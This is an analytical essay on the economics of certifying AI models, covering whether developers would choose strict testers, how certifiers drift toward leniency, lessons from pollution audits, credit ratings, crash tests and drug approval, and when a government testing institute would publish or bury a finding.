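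*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) summarises two well-known reasons why developers may not all come forward. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that only those with good enough results disclose them if disclosure itself harms the discloser. Suppose delay and the risk to trade secrets hurt a developer as much as losing 12 points of confidence. The two best developers still take the test, but the third would end up with the equivalent of 58%, less than the 60% it gets by staying untested with the bottom two. It therefore stays untested, and the public can't tell those three apart.

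Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also fails if the public doesn't know whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. In the running example, suppose the strict tester has time for only some models, and developers announce every pass and hide every failure. A model with no announced result may have failed, or it may never have been tested.

| Share of models tested | Public confidence in a model with no announced result |
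|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 100% | 20% |

When testing is rare, a developer that hides a failure loses almost nothing. Government testing of AI is closer to the top of this table than the bottom, because a model may have no published result for many innocent reasons. A public list of the models an institute asked to test, with the developers' answers, would make a refusal more informative without disclosing any result.

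The meaning of a missing certificate also depends on who requests certification. In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare requests by sellers with requests by buyers. A missing certificate suggests that the seller had something to hide if the decision was the seller's, but reveals nothing about quality if it was the buyer's. When a government chooses which models to request for testing, an untested model may just have been low on its list.

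People may not hold a firm's silence against it even when they should. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could show information to another or withhold it. The informed players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. On average, the informed players predicted the others' behavior accurately, and they withheld information accordingly. Customers for the most advanced AI models get little feedback of this kind, because there are few launches and a hidden fault may take months to show.

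The risk of looking suspicious for refusing is therefore a weak reason for developers to accept testing today, though it could become a stronger one if testing became routine. It is also a weaker reason to choose a strict tester than it seems, because a developer can avoid suspicion by going to a lax one, unless the public knows the difference.

### How strict a tester a developer would choose

Kamenica and Gentzkow work out what test a persuader would design. Their example is a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. After a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only that 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It implicates 60% of defendants, and half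 of those are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge has no better option, even knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get more convictions.

A developer selling to the bank that wants 90% confidence faces the same problem. It wants every acceptable model to pass, which is 80 models in 100. It also wants as many unacceptable ones as possible to pass without taking the bank's confidence below 90%. That allows 8.9 of the 20, since 80 out of 88.9 is 90%. The developer's ideal tester therefore has a false-pass rate of about 44%. For an audience that demands confidence *t*, at least as high as the confidence it starts with, the ideal false-pass rate is

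[P(A) / P(U)] × (1 − t) / t

where the first bracket is the odds that a model is acceptable before the test, 4 to 1 in the example.

| Confidence the audience demands | Developer's ideal false-pass rate | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 44% | 89% |
| 95% | 21% | 84% |
| 99% | 4% | 81% |

Developers want a tester that is as strict as their audience requires and no stricter. A developer whose customers demand 95% confidence would be almost content with the strict tester's false-pass rate of 20%. If customers are already satisfied, the developer wants a tester that passes every model.

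The bank gains nothing from the developer's ideal test. A bank that requires 90% confidence must think that using an unacceptable model is nine times as bad as using an acceptable one is good. If it buys every model that passes that test, then for every 100 models tested it gains 80 units from the acceptable ones and loses 80 from the unacceptable ones (8.9 × 9). With the strict tester it gains 76 and loses 36, for a net gain of 40, compared with 80 from a perfect tester. The bank also considers only its own losses. People harmed by a criminal who uses the bank's chosen model have no say in the threshold, and would probably have set it higher.

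Still, the developer's interests are closer to the public's than this suggests. The strict tester gives a clean result 80% of the time, compared with 89% for the developer's ideal. Almost half of that gap arises because the strict tester mistakenly fails four acceptable models in every 100 it tests, which doesn't benefit the public either. A tester that made fewer of these mistakes could become more attractive to developers without becoming laxer.

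### What certifiers do to attract applicants

Developers do not design the tests, but a certifier that needs developers to apply has a reason to offer a test they like. The economics of certification suggests several ways this can weaken the test.

In the most extreme case, the certificate gives the public almost no information. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds conditions in which a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. The unravelling example shows why developers would still pay for a certificate. If a certifier passed all five developers, and the public assumed that a developer without a certificate was the 50% one, all five would apply. The public would treat each certified developer as average, which means 70% likely to be good, and each developer would pay up to whatever the extra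 20 points of trust were worth to it.

That result assumes a market where every worthwhile sale would happen without the certifier, so Lizzeri's certificates only redistribute money, as Stahl and Strausz point out. A bank that refuses to buy without strong evidence would have no use for such a certificate. The result also assumes that the certifier charges the same price for every certificate. If it could charge more for a better one, it would earn most by revealing everything. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

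A less extreme certifier aims for moderate accuracy. In *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013), the certifier charges a fixed fee in advance, so it wants as many applicants as possible. Good sellers prefer an accurate certifier. Bad sellers want good sellers to apply, because everyone who passes gets the same certificate, but they don't want to be caught themselves. If a sale is worth 1 to a bad seller and applying costs 0.25, the seller will avoid a tester that passes only 20% of bad products but may apply to one that passes 44%. The certifier's profit therefore rises with its reputation for accuracy up to a point and then falls. A certifier whose reputation is past that point has a reason to test less carefully, to show bad sellers that they have a chance of passing.

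The public benefits if a strict tester deters developers from submitting bad products. But this gives strict testers another innocent reason for never having failed a model, since the worst models may never be submitted.

In Bouvard and Levy's model, competition between certifiers can push them toward accuracy or toward laxity. If each seller can use only one certifier, the more accurate one takes the whole market, because the good sellers choose it and the bad ones have to follow. If sellers can collect several certificates, each certifier is tempted to be laxer than a monopolist would be, to make up for the extra scrutiny from the others. AI developers are in the second situation, because they can work with both government institutes and private evaluators.

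A certifier can also protect its applicants by staying quiet about failures. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) begins with scientific journals, which do not announce the papers they reject. Authors can therefore try a demanding journal first and move to an easier one if rejected. In the paper's model, demanding certifiers hide rejections because publishing them would drive applicants away.

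Suppose developers take the models that the strict tester fails to the lax tester, and the two testers' mistakes are independent. Only 21% of the models that then pass are acceptable, but a reader who didn't know about the first test would be 81% confident in each of them. A reader who suspected an earlier failure would be somewhere between 21% and 81% confident, and would also have less trust in developers who had gone to the lax tester for innocent reasons.

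Farhi and colleagues also distinguish sellers that fear information from sellers that like it, as with the two banks. A seller prefers a certifier that reveals little if its buyers would accept the product on average and it mainly wants people to adopt it. If some customers will pay extra for proven high quality, the seller prefers a certifier that reveals more.

Even a certifier that cares only about informing the public may have to withhold some of what it learns. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, consider such a certifier, which measures quality exactly but depends on firms to apply. A mediocre firm may not want its exact score published. If the certifier reports only "pass", the firm shares a grade with better firms and is more willing to apply.

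In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applying costs a firm 0.4. With exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. With a single pass mark at 0.5, everyone above 0.5 applies. The best arrangement they describe for this case is an "honours" scheme, in which firms between 0.4 and 0.8 get a plain pass and firms above 0.8 get their exact scores. Their formulas give the public's average squared error about each firm's quality:

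| Scheme | Firms that apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | None | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | Above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| Pass only | Above 0.5 | 0.021 |
| Honours | Above 0.4 | 0.011 |

Existing labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found data on 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, and only five of them gave exact grades or more than a few levels. By contrast, all five mandatory labels gave that much detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen caution that governments may be more likely to require a label where quality is easy to measure. Asseyer and Weksler similarly conclude that when sellers do not know their own quality at first, a regulator can sometimes get more information to the market by making the test less precise. They mention the American Energy Star label, which has only a few grades and covers 96% of the dishwasher market.

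A tester can be strict even if it reports only a coarse grade, since a model may have to survive a very hard test to earn a "pass". A tester that detects almost nothing can still write a detailed report.

### A tester that charges no fee

The British and American institutes are not funded by developers' fees, so the motives in the economic models of Lizzeri and of Bouvard and Levy do not apply to them directly. A public tester loses no revenue when developers choose not to submit unacceptable AI models, though it may be tempted to be lenient in exchange for access.

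Kamenica and Gentzkow's model also gives the developer too much control. Their persuader designs the test, whereas a developer dealing with a government institute can mostly only accept or refuse one. When the audience wants 90% confidence, the developer would prefer a false-pass rate of 44%, but it would accept a perfect tester over no test, because it would make the sale 80% of the time with the perfect tester and never without a test. When the audience wants only 75%, the developer would refuse even the lax tester. The strictness developers will tolerate therefore depends more on how demanding their audiences are than on how lenient the institute is. The developer's preferred false-pass rate matters more if it can choose between testers or bargain over the terms of a test.

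The model gives developers too little freedom by assuming that nobody can distort or conceal the result once it is known. Institutes and developers both choose what to publish, so the public often faces Dye's problem of not knowing what silence means.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier is the closest to a government institute, because it isn't trying to make money and needs voluntary cooperation. Their theory gives a more charitable explanation for AISI's anonymous reports, which is that a little vagueness may have encouraged more developers to take part. But it assumes that the certifier measures quality exactly and that each firm already knows its score, and neither is true of AI testing. An honours scheme, such as naming only the developers with the strongest safeguards, would also be hard for AISI to apply. There are so few leading developers that naming the best two would make the rest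 much easier to identify.

Stahl and Strausz allow that certification on the buyer's side may serve society better if someone subsidises it. A government institute is similar, because taxpayers pay it to check models on everyone's behalf, though a subsidy alone does not secure access to an unreleased model.

### Who demands more than developers already offer

Government officials are the audience most likely to be demanding. They can restrict a model, as Washington did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, and they buy AI for sensitive work. But they can often read the tester's private findings, and a minister can ask the tester how often it misses faults. So a strict tester could help a developer a great deal without ever publishing a failure. The gain from visible strictness has to come from people who see only what the tester publishes, such as foreign governments, insurers, corporate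 customers and voters.

Voters in the United States say they want testing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share supported making companies disclose their safety tests, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Trump and Harris voters support safety testing about equally, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*.

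Public trust in business is also low. Gallup (2025) found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Verasight found that 43% thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

A government tester does not automatically have the public's trust either. In another survey, Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% the government and 37% each company. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above". Of those who chose some form of governance, more than half picked a partnership between countries or between government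 and business over the US government or private firms alone. The question was about running AI, a bigger job than testing it, but the answers suggest that joint work by the British and American institutes might persuade people whom neither would persuade alone.

These polls measure political demand, which matters to a developer mainly as a threat. If voters who distrust AI companies push for mandatory testing or bans, a credible voluntary tester might relieve some of the pressure. This effect could be large, but it would appear only past a threshold. Supporting a test in a survey also commits people to nothing, and the pollsters didn't ask whether they would pay more for a tested model or stop using an untested one.

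Experiments on purchases give less support to the third premise. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. Each person had one of four advisers: an automated one with no quality information, an automated one certified by a reliable agency, an automated one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences, or a certified human. The type of assurance made almost no difference to how much people trusted the adviser or how much money they gave it. The median investment was higher with the proven adviser, at €65,000 compared with €50,000, but the paper reports this only as a descriptive difference. Learning that the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust much more.

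Earlier studies that Tausch and colleagues review had mixed results. Two found that labels had no effect on trust, one of them for AI certification specifically. Another found that seals on shopping websites raised trust and reduced customers' worries. In a survey, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. People may say they value certification but ignore it when they decide.

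Another possible explanation is that labels work only below a "trust tipping point" and add nothing for people who already trust the product enough. This is close to the example of the two banks. If so, the millions of people who already use AI products would give developers little reason to want a strict tester. The reason would have to come from people who are still reluctant to use them.

Interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) suggest that the source of a label matters too. Interviewees preferred the idea of labels from an unbiased outside authority, and one worried about a system where anyone could make up their own label.

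Even so, Tausch and colleagues' experiment does not test the argument directly, because it told participants that the certifying agency was reliable but did not vary how often the agency turned applicants down. If the argument is right, a certificate should be worth more from an agency that has publicly failed other firms. To test this, researchers could tell half the participants that the agency had refused one applicant in five and the other half that it had never refused anyone, then compare how much money each group handed over. This experiment would be most useful with people who buy AI for banks, hospitals and government departments, since they are more likely than ordinary consumers to ask who did the testing and what else that tester has found.

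## Evidence from audits, credit ratings, crash tests and drug approval

Pollution auditors, credit rating agencies, crash testers and drug regulators all tell outsiders whether a firm or its product is acceptable. Their histories show what happens when a firm pays for its own assessment, when it can shop around for a tester, and when it cannot avoid being tested. None of them matches AI testing exactly, and the differences matter as much as the results.

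### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked the accuracy of these reports in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by sending independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places soon afterwards.

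The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Week-to-week variation in pollution could explain a mismatch at any one plant, but not why so many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Some auditors probably took no measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000.

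These results give a minimum false-pass rate in a real market. If 59 plants in 100 are over the limit and the auditors report only seven as over it, at least 52 of the 59 have passed. The table gives the same calculation for all the pollutants together, under the usual system and under the experimental one that Duflo and colleagues then tried.

| | Over the limit, by repeat measurement | Over the limit, by the auditor | False-pass rate (at least) | Chance that a clean reading is right (at most) |
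|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system, particles only | 59% | 7% | 88% | 44% |
| Usual system, all pollutants | 44.3% | 15.5% | 65% | 66% |
| Experimental system, all pollutants | 38.5% | 33.1% | 14% | 92% |

Under the usual system, someone who knew that 41% of plants were within the limit for particles should have been at most 44% confident that a plant with a clean audit was within it. The lax tester in the running example, with its false-pass rate of 90%, is therefore realistic.

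Plants bought these reports because a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so a plant gained little from a believable one. The system had sensible rules against abuse, but they still let plants hire their own auditors. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

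The experiment covered 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. The engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

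False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the experimental group, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's pattern of enforcement. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where a penalty was likely.

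The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on each other. With repeat visits alone, for instance, an auditor who wanted plants to hire him again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

A second paper from the same experiment, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), bears more directly on whether firms gain from a strict tester. In the ordinary market, where plants chose their own auditors, most auditors understated pollution but a few were accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared an auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy with one at the 25th. The more accurate auditor earned about 12% more per audit, and his clients received 22% fewer costly penalties. Their best explanation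 is that cleaner plants used accurate auditors to signal to the regulator that they were clean. The head of the regulator said his staff knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

This is close to the argument's fourth line, since it describes firms paying extra for a tester that might expose them. But the evidence is thin, because it rests on 17 auditors and the difference in pay could easily be due to chance, though the difference in penalties is statistically much stronger. The audience was also a single expert office with its own inspectors, whereas a bank choosing an AI model has no comparable way to learn which testers are strict.

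India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Rules that took effect in August 2025 assign environmental auditors to projects at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. An expert at the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, told the magazine that audit findings rarely become public. If that continues, only the government will be able to reward a clean plant.

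The main difference in AI testing is that developers do not hire the British or American institute, so neither has to win business by being lenient. AI testing also lacks a legal limit to measure models against and routine repeat tests, both of which helped make the experiment possible.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings began without help from the companies being rated. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds by risk, and sold it to the public. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) find in *The Value of Ratings* that his grades moved bond prices although no law required anyone to use them. When he rated a bond lower than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher return to hold it. Public information could explain most of his ratings, so he could have produced them even if railroads that disliked their grades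 had refused to cooperate.

In 1970 Moody's began charging companies to rate the bonds they issued, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. In the four years between, the two agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during those years and rose to the same level once S&P also charged issuers. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category, and it saved the typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

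Later research disputes what that rise means. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the switch, and interprets the higher ratings as more informative. This is possibly because paying clients share more information, in which case the arrangement that creates the conflict of interest also improves the ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which also charges issuers, was less strict and no more accurate, so who pays does not by itself determine how strict or accurate an agency is.

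The evidence of inflated ratings is stronger for the complicated securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In their Gujarat study, Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. The agency had a business-oriented team that issued ratings and a surveillance team that monitored them afterwards. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's staff could therefore judge the risk better than its published ratings reflected, which points to a failure of disclosure as well as of detection in the false-pass formula. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compares ratings of the same companies by an agency that charges issuers and one that charges investors.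 The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

By then Moody's had been rating bonds for almost a century. Barnett argues in *Intermediaries revisited* that a long reputation can make a certifier less careful to protect it, because a new rival needs years to build trust and users find it hard to switch. An established certifier can therefore let quality slip until just before its users would rather take a chance on somebody else. Barnett also notes that before the crisis nearly all the leading financial certifiers gave up forms of organisation, such as partnerships, that had limited how much profit their owners and managers could take out. Moody's employees later testified in congressional hearings that after the company listed its shares, it encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share.

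Regulation protected the agencies further. White (2010), in *Markets*, recounts that American regulators required financial institutions to use the agencies' judgements. The Securities and Exchange Commission decided which agencies counted. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the commission designated only four more firms over 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to the original three by the end of 2000. An institution that has to hold highly rated bonds will want the rating even if it doubts it. This is the same problem as in Gujarat, but in a market with expert customers and a great deal of money at risk.

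AI institutes need access from developers rather than fees. Jiang and colleagues and Strobl and Xia both found that leniency grows with the amount of business at stake. If the same is true of access, testers should be most lenient with the developers whose next model they most want to see. The history also counts against a law that requires every model to have a clean result without checking how good the test was, because it would create demand for clean results of any quality.

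### The first crash tests

Before 1997, European car makers had to meet only basic legal standards for crash safety, and they kept their own test results private. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, began publishing results for named cars in February 1997. Its backers were the British, Swedish and Dutch governments and the FIA, the international motoring federation, according to the website CarSession.

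The first batch was seven small cars, which could earn up to four stars for protecting their occupants. The Ford Fiesta got three and the Rover 100 got one. Rover took the 100 off the market a few months later, according to the AA, a British motoring organisation. The timing suggests that the result hurt the car, but doesn't prove that it caused the withdrawal.

Carmakers objected that the standard was absurd. According to the AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), they claimed that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass and that none could earn four stars. Five months after the first results, Euro NCAP (1997) awarded four stars to the Volvo S40, the only one of 13 family cars to get them. The AA dates the change in the industry's attitude to that result.

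Volvo soon wanted more testing. Its larger S70 had earned three stars in 1998. When Euro NCAP added a test that slides a car sideways into a pole, Volvo commissioned one to show that the S70's head airbag would pass. It passed, and the 1999 model got a fourth star. The car magazine Evo recounts that Renault was disappointed by three stars for its Laguna and made safety a priority for later models. In June 2001 the new Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, according to the European Commission. Renault's Modus also earned five stars in November 2004, after sceptics had said that a small car never could.

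The Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle* described five stars as a possible "passport to increased sales", and by the programme's twentieth anniversary carmakers regularly advertised their ratings. A good rating was worth advertising partly because the early tests were strict. If all 13 family cars had earned four stars in 1997, Volvo's rating would not have distinguished it from the other 12.

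Euro NCAP did not need a maker's consent to test a mass-market car, because a tester with a budget can buy one and crash it. Autocar calls the programme voluntary, and no law required makers to earn any stars, but a maker could not have kept a popular car out of the results by refusing to cooperate. AI testers have the same advantage once a model is on public sale, but not before its launch.

The crash-test programme also had a published scale, so one star was a failure by a stated standard. Neither AI institute has yet issued a verdict of that kind. The programme could tell carmakers what the tests were, because a car built to survive a known crash will usually be safer in real ones. But an AI developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them without fixing the underlying fault.

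Euro NCAP's star ratings have become less informative as the programme has succeeded. The European Commission says new cars now typically earn five stars. A tester in that position has to keep adding harder tests, as Euro NCAP did with the pole test.

### A drug regulator that companies defend

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. The company usually pays for the clinical trials and submits the results, and the agency can refuse approval. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of how the FDA came to wield this power, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's main source of power has been its reputation for competence and vigilance, and that this reputation has also limited what it can do.

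By reputation he means something broader than popularity with voters. He told the Harvard Gazette in 2010 that much of the agency's power depends on how various groups see it, and his research drew on the records of medical associations, drug companies, research hospitals, foreign regulators and politicians. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, admired the history but found it less useful for explaining "what makes regulators tick".

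Drug companies have sometimes defended the agency in public, and three cases stand out.

In September 2020, when many Americans feared that political pressure would rush the approval of a Covid vaccine, the heads of nine vaccine makers pledged to seek approval only after a large final-stage trial showed that their vaccine was safe and effective. In April 2023, hundreds of drug-industry executives, including Pfizer's chief executive, signed an open letter against a Texas judge's decision to suspend the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. In March 2025, after the FDA's top vaccine regulator resigned under pressure, the biotechnology trade group BIO warned that losing experienced leaders would erode scientific standards.

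The 2023 letter shows that companies want approvals to be final, but they would want that from a lenient regulator too. The 2025 warning mentions standards, but a company with a drug under review also needs an agency with enough experienced staff to reach a decision. The vaccine pledge is much better evidence. People could refuse a vaccine even if the FDA had approved it, so an approval that looked political might have been worth little to the company that won it. The vaccine makers were like the developer selling to the bank that demands 90% confidence. The promise was also easier to make because nine rivals made it together, so none would lose ground to another signatory by waiting.

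Companies may have a less flattering reason to speak well of the FDA, which is that they need its permission for every new product. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, opens with a young drug salesman, later president of the biotechnology firm Genentech, who tries to cross a Brazilian airstrip and backs down when a soldier points a rifle at him.

Even a reputation built over a century can weaken quickly. In 2025 the former FDA commissioner Robert Califf said that "the FDA as we've known it is finished". A former member of the agency's drug centre, reviewing Carpenter's book in Asterisk, wrote that more ex-colleagues than they could count had left within a few months, through layoffs or resignations. Departures like these make old evidence of an agency's strictness out of date. Drug companies still have to apply to the FDA even if they lose faith in it, but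 an AI developer that lost faith in CAISI after its staff left could stop sending it models.

### What the strict testers had in common

The table sets the cases beside AI testing on the four points that seem to matter most.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Can the firm walk away? | Does the audience act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, usual system | The plant | The plant | Not legally | Seldom; the regulator distrusted most reports |
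| Gujarat audits, experiment | A central fund | Researchers, at random | Not legally | Yes, against the worst polluters |
| Bond ratings from 1909 | Readers | Readers | No | Yes |
| Bond ratings since the 1970s | Mostly the issuer | Mostly the issuer | Yes, at a cost | Yes, partly because rules require it |
| Euro NCAP | Governments and motoring bodies, mainly | The programme picks the cars | Not once the car is on sale | Yes |
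| US drug approval | Taxpayers and company fees | The law | Only by giving up the US market | Yes; no approval, no sale |
| AI institutes, before release | Taxpayers | Institute and developer, by agreement | Yes | Unclear |

Who pays the tester matters less than critics of the rating agencies often suppose. The FDA collects fees from the companies it judges, but they can't take a rejected drug to a more lenient US agency. S&P charges issuers and is still stricter than Egan-Jones. Gujarat's usual system was dangerous because the plant both paid the auditor and could replace him. A developer can't dismiss an AI institute, but it can give its next model to a different tester.

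A tester needs an audience that acts on its results and cares whether they are right. Car buyers and people deciding whether to take a new vaccine had an obvious reason to care. Many bond investors acted on ratings because rules required them to, and Gujarat's regulator collected audits it did not believe. A government that bought only models with a clean result, and never asked how the tester had reached it, would repeat that mistake.

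The last condition is the difficult one for AI. In the Gujarat experiment, the crash tests and drug approval, firms could not avoid a strict tester without giving up something they badly wanted. Stricter auditing in Gujarat did not noticeably reduce the share of plants that submitted audits. About 70% of plants in the experimental group submitted one in each of the two years, compared with 74% and then 64% of the others. But plants were legally required to submit an audit. These cases show that a strict tester can survive when firms have to accept it, and that some firms then come to value it, but they don't show that firms would have stayed if they had been free to leave.

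Two episodes come closer. Gujarat's cleaner plants could have hired a lax auditor for less money, but some seem to have paid for an accurate one. Volvo could have left the S70 with three stars, but it paid for another test from a programme whose results had embarrassed much of the car industry. In both cases the firms had reason to expect a good result, which fits the earlier finding that a developer gains from strict testing when its model is better than the public thinks.

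In both cases, the firm also could not avoid being tested. The law required the plants to submit some kind of audit, and Volvo's three stars were already public. A developer whose unreleased model has never been tested has no poor score to improve on. It might get one if an institute tested the model it already sells to the public and published the result, and it would then have the same reason as Volvo to volunteer for a closer look.

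## Whether developers keep giving access to a tester that criticises them

Euro NCAP could buy Volvo's cars without the company's permission, but a government institute can test an AI model before launch only if the developer gives it access. An institute that publicly reports a serious fault in an unreleased model risks losing access to the next one, so it has a reason to keep quiet even if nobody asks it to.

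### Publish or bury

Suppose that the tester has told the developer about the fault and now has to decide whether to tell the public. If it publishes, there is a probability p that it loses access worth A. If it buries the finding, there is a probability q that outsiders discover this, and it loses a reputation worth R. Publishing costs pA on average and burying costs qR, so a tester that cared only about its own position would publish when

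qR > pA

For example, suppose a tester values its access and its reputation at 100 each. If publishing a finding has a 20% chance of ending its access, and a withheld finding has a 10% chance of coming out and destroying its reputation, the tester loses 20 on average by publishing and 10 by withholding. It is better off staying silent unless the chance of exposure rises above 20%.

Many officials would publish a critical report even if it put the tester's access at risk, because they think publishing is their job. But a public-spirited official can also be tempted to withhold one. Access lets the tester get faults repaired, and its director might sincerely believe that losing access over one critical report would prevent many future repairs.

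How much a tester can expect to lose by publishing also depends on how many developers there are. If it works with 20 equally important developers and only the one it criticises would leave, a report puts 5 units of access at risk instead of 100, and the average loss is 1 unit. With four developers the average loss is 5, which is still less than the tester would lose by burying the report. But if one firm builds the models that the government most needs to understand, access to that firm alone might be worth 60 units. Criticising it would then lose the tester 12 units on average, which again gives the tester a reason to stay silent. AI is close to this last case, because only a handful of firms build the most capable models.

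If a developer stops giving a tester access, the tester may lose only the early look, because it can examine most models once they are on sale. But the developer's threat to leave is more convincing if it can take its next model to a different tester.

The chance of exposure is harder to judge, because outsiders may discover a fault without learning that the tester knew about it. A tester that hid the fault then looks the same as one that missed it. In the running example, the strict tester has a false-pass rate of 20% and the lax tester has one of 90%. If the public is 99% sure that a tester is strict and then finds a serious fault in a model it passed, its confidence that the tester is strict falls only to 96%. For a new tester that the public thought equally likely to be strict or lax, that confidence falls from 50% to 18%.

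An established tester therefore risks little if someone discovers a single fault. Its reputation is fully at stake only if someone, such as a former employee or an outside inspector with the right to read its files, shows that it knew about the fault. Such an inspector would be most useful for checking testers that the public already trusts.

### When a certifier can afford to be honest

Economists have studied certifiers that face a similar choice but are tempted by bribes. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) describes a model in which a new producer arrives in each period with a product whose quality only the producer knows. The producer can pay the certifier's fee for an honest test, or accept a secret offer of a top certificate for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality by using the product, and they never trust the certifier again after one false certificate.

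The certifier has to weigh one bribe today against all its future fees. Let δ be how much it values the next period's income compared with this period's, f its fee, c its cost of testing, and λ the share of a bribe's value that it can actually enjoy. With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, it stays honest if

δ ≥ λ(1 − f) / [λ(1 − f) + (1 − 2f)(f − c)]

The term λ(1 − f) is the most the certifier can gain from a bribe, and the last term is its profit per period from honest work. If testing is free and the fee is 0.25, a certifier that gets the full value of a bribe stays honest only if it values the next period at least 86% as much as this one. If it gets only a fifth of the bribe's value, 55% is enough.

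Strausz includes λ because bribes are often indirect, and mentions the lucrative extra deals that the auditor Andersen allegedly got from Enron. Continued access to unreleased models would also be an indirect reward, which a government tester can't spend but may still value highly.

A certifier that expects more work in future has more to lose by cheating, so in this model honesty is easiest to sustain when one certifier does all the work. By that reasoning, a single institute that tests every leading AI model has a stronger motive to be honest than several institutes that each test a few.

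In the main version of the model, however, each producer seeks certification only once. A producer that refuses the bribe can still insist on an honest test, but it can't punish the certifier by taking its next product elsewhere, as an AI developer can. An institute that does all the testing may have a stronger motive to be honest, but that motive is weaker when there are only a few developers, because any firm it criticises supplies a large part of its future work.

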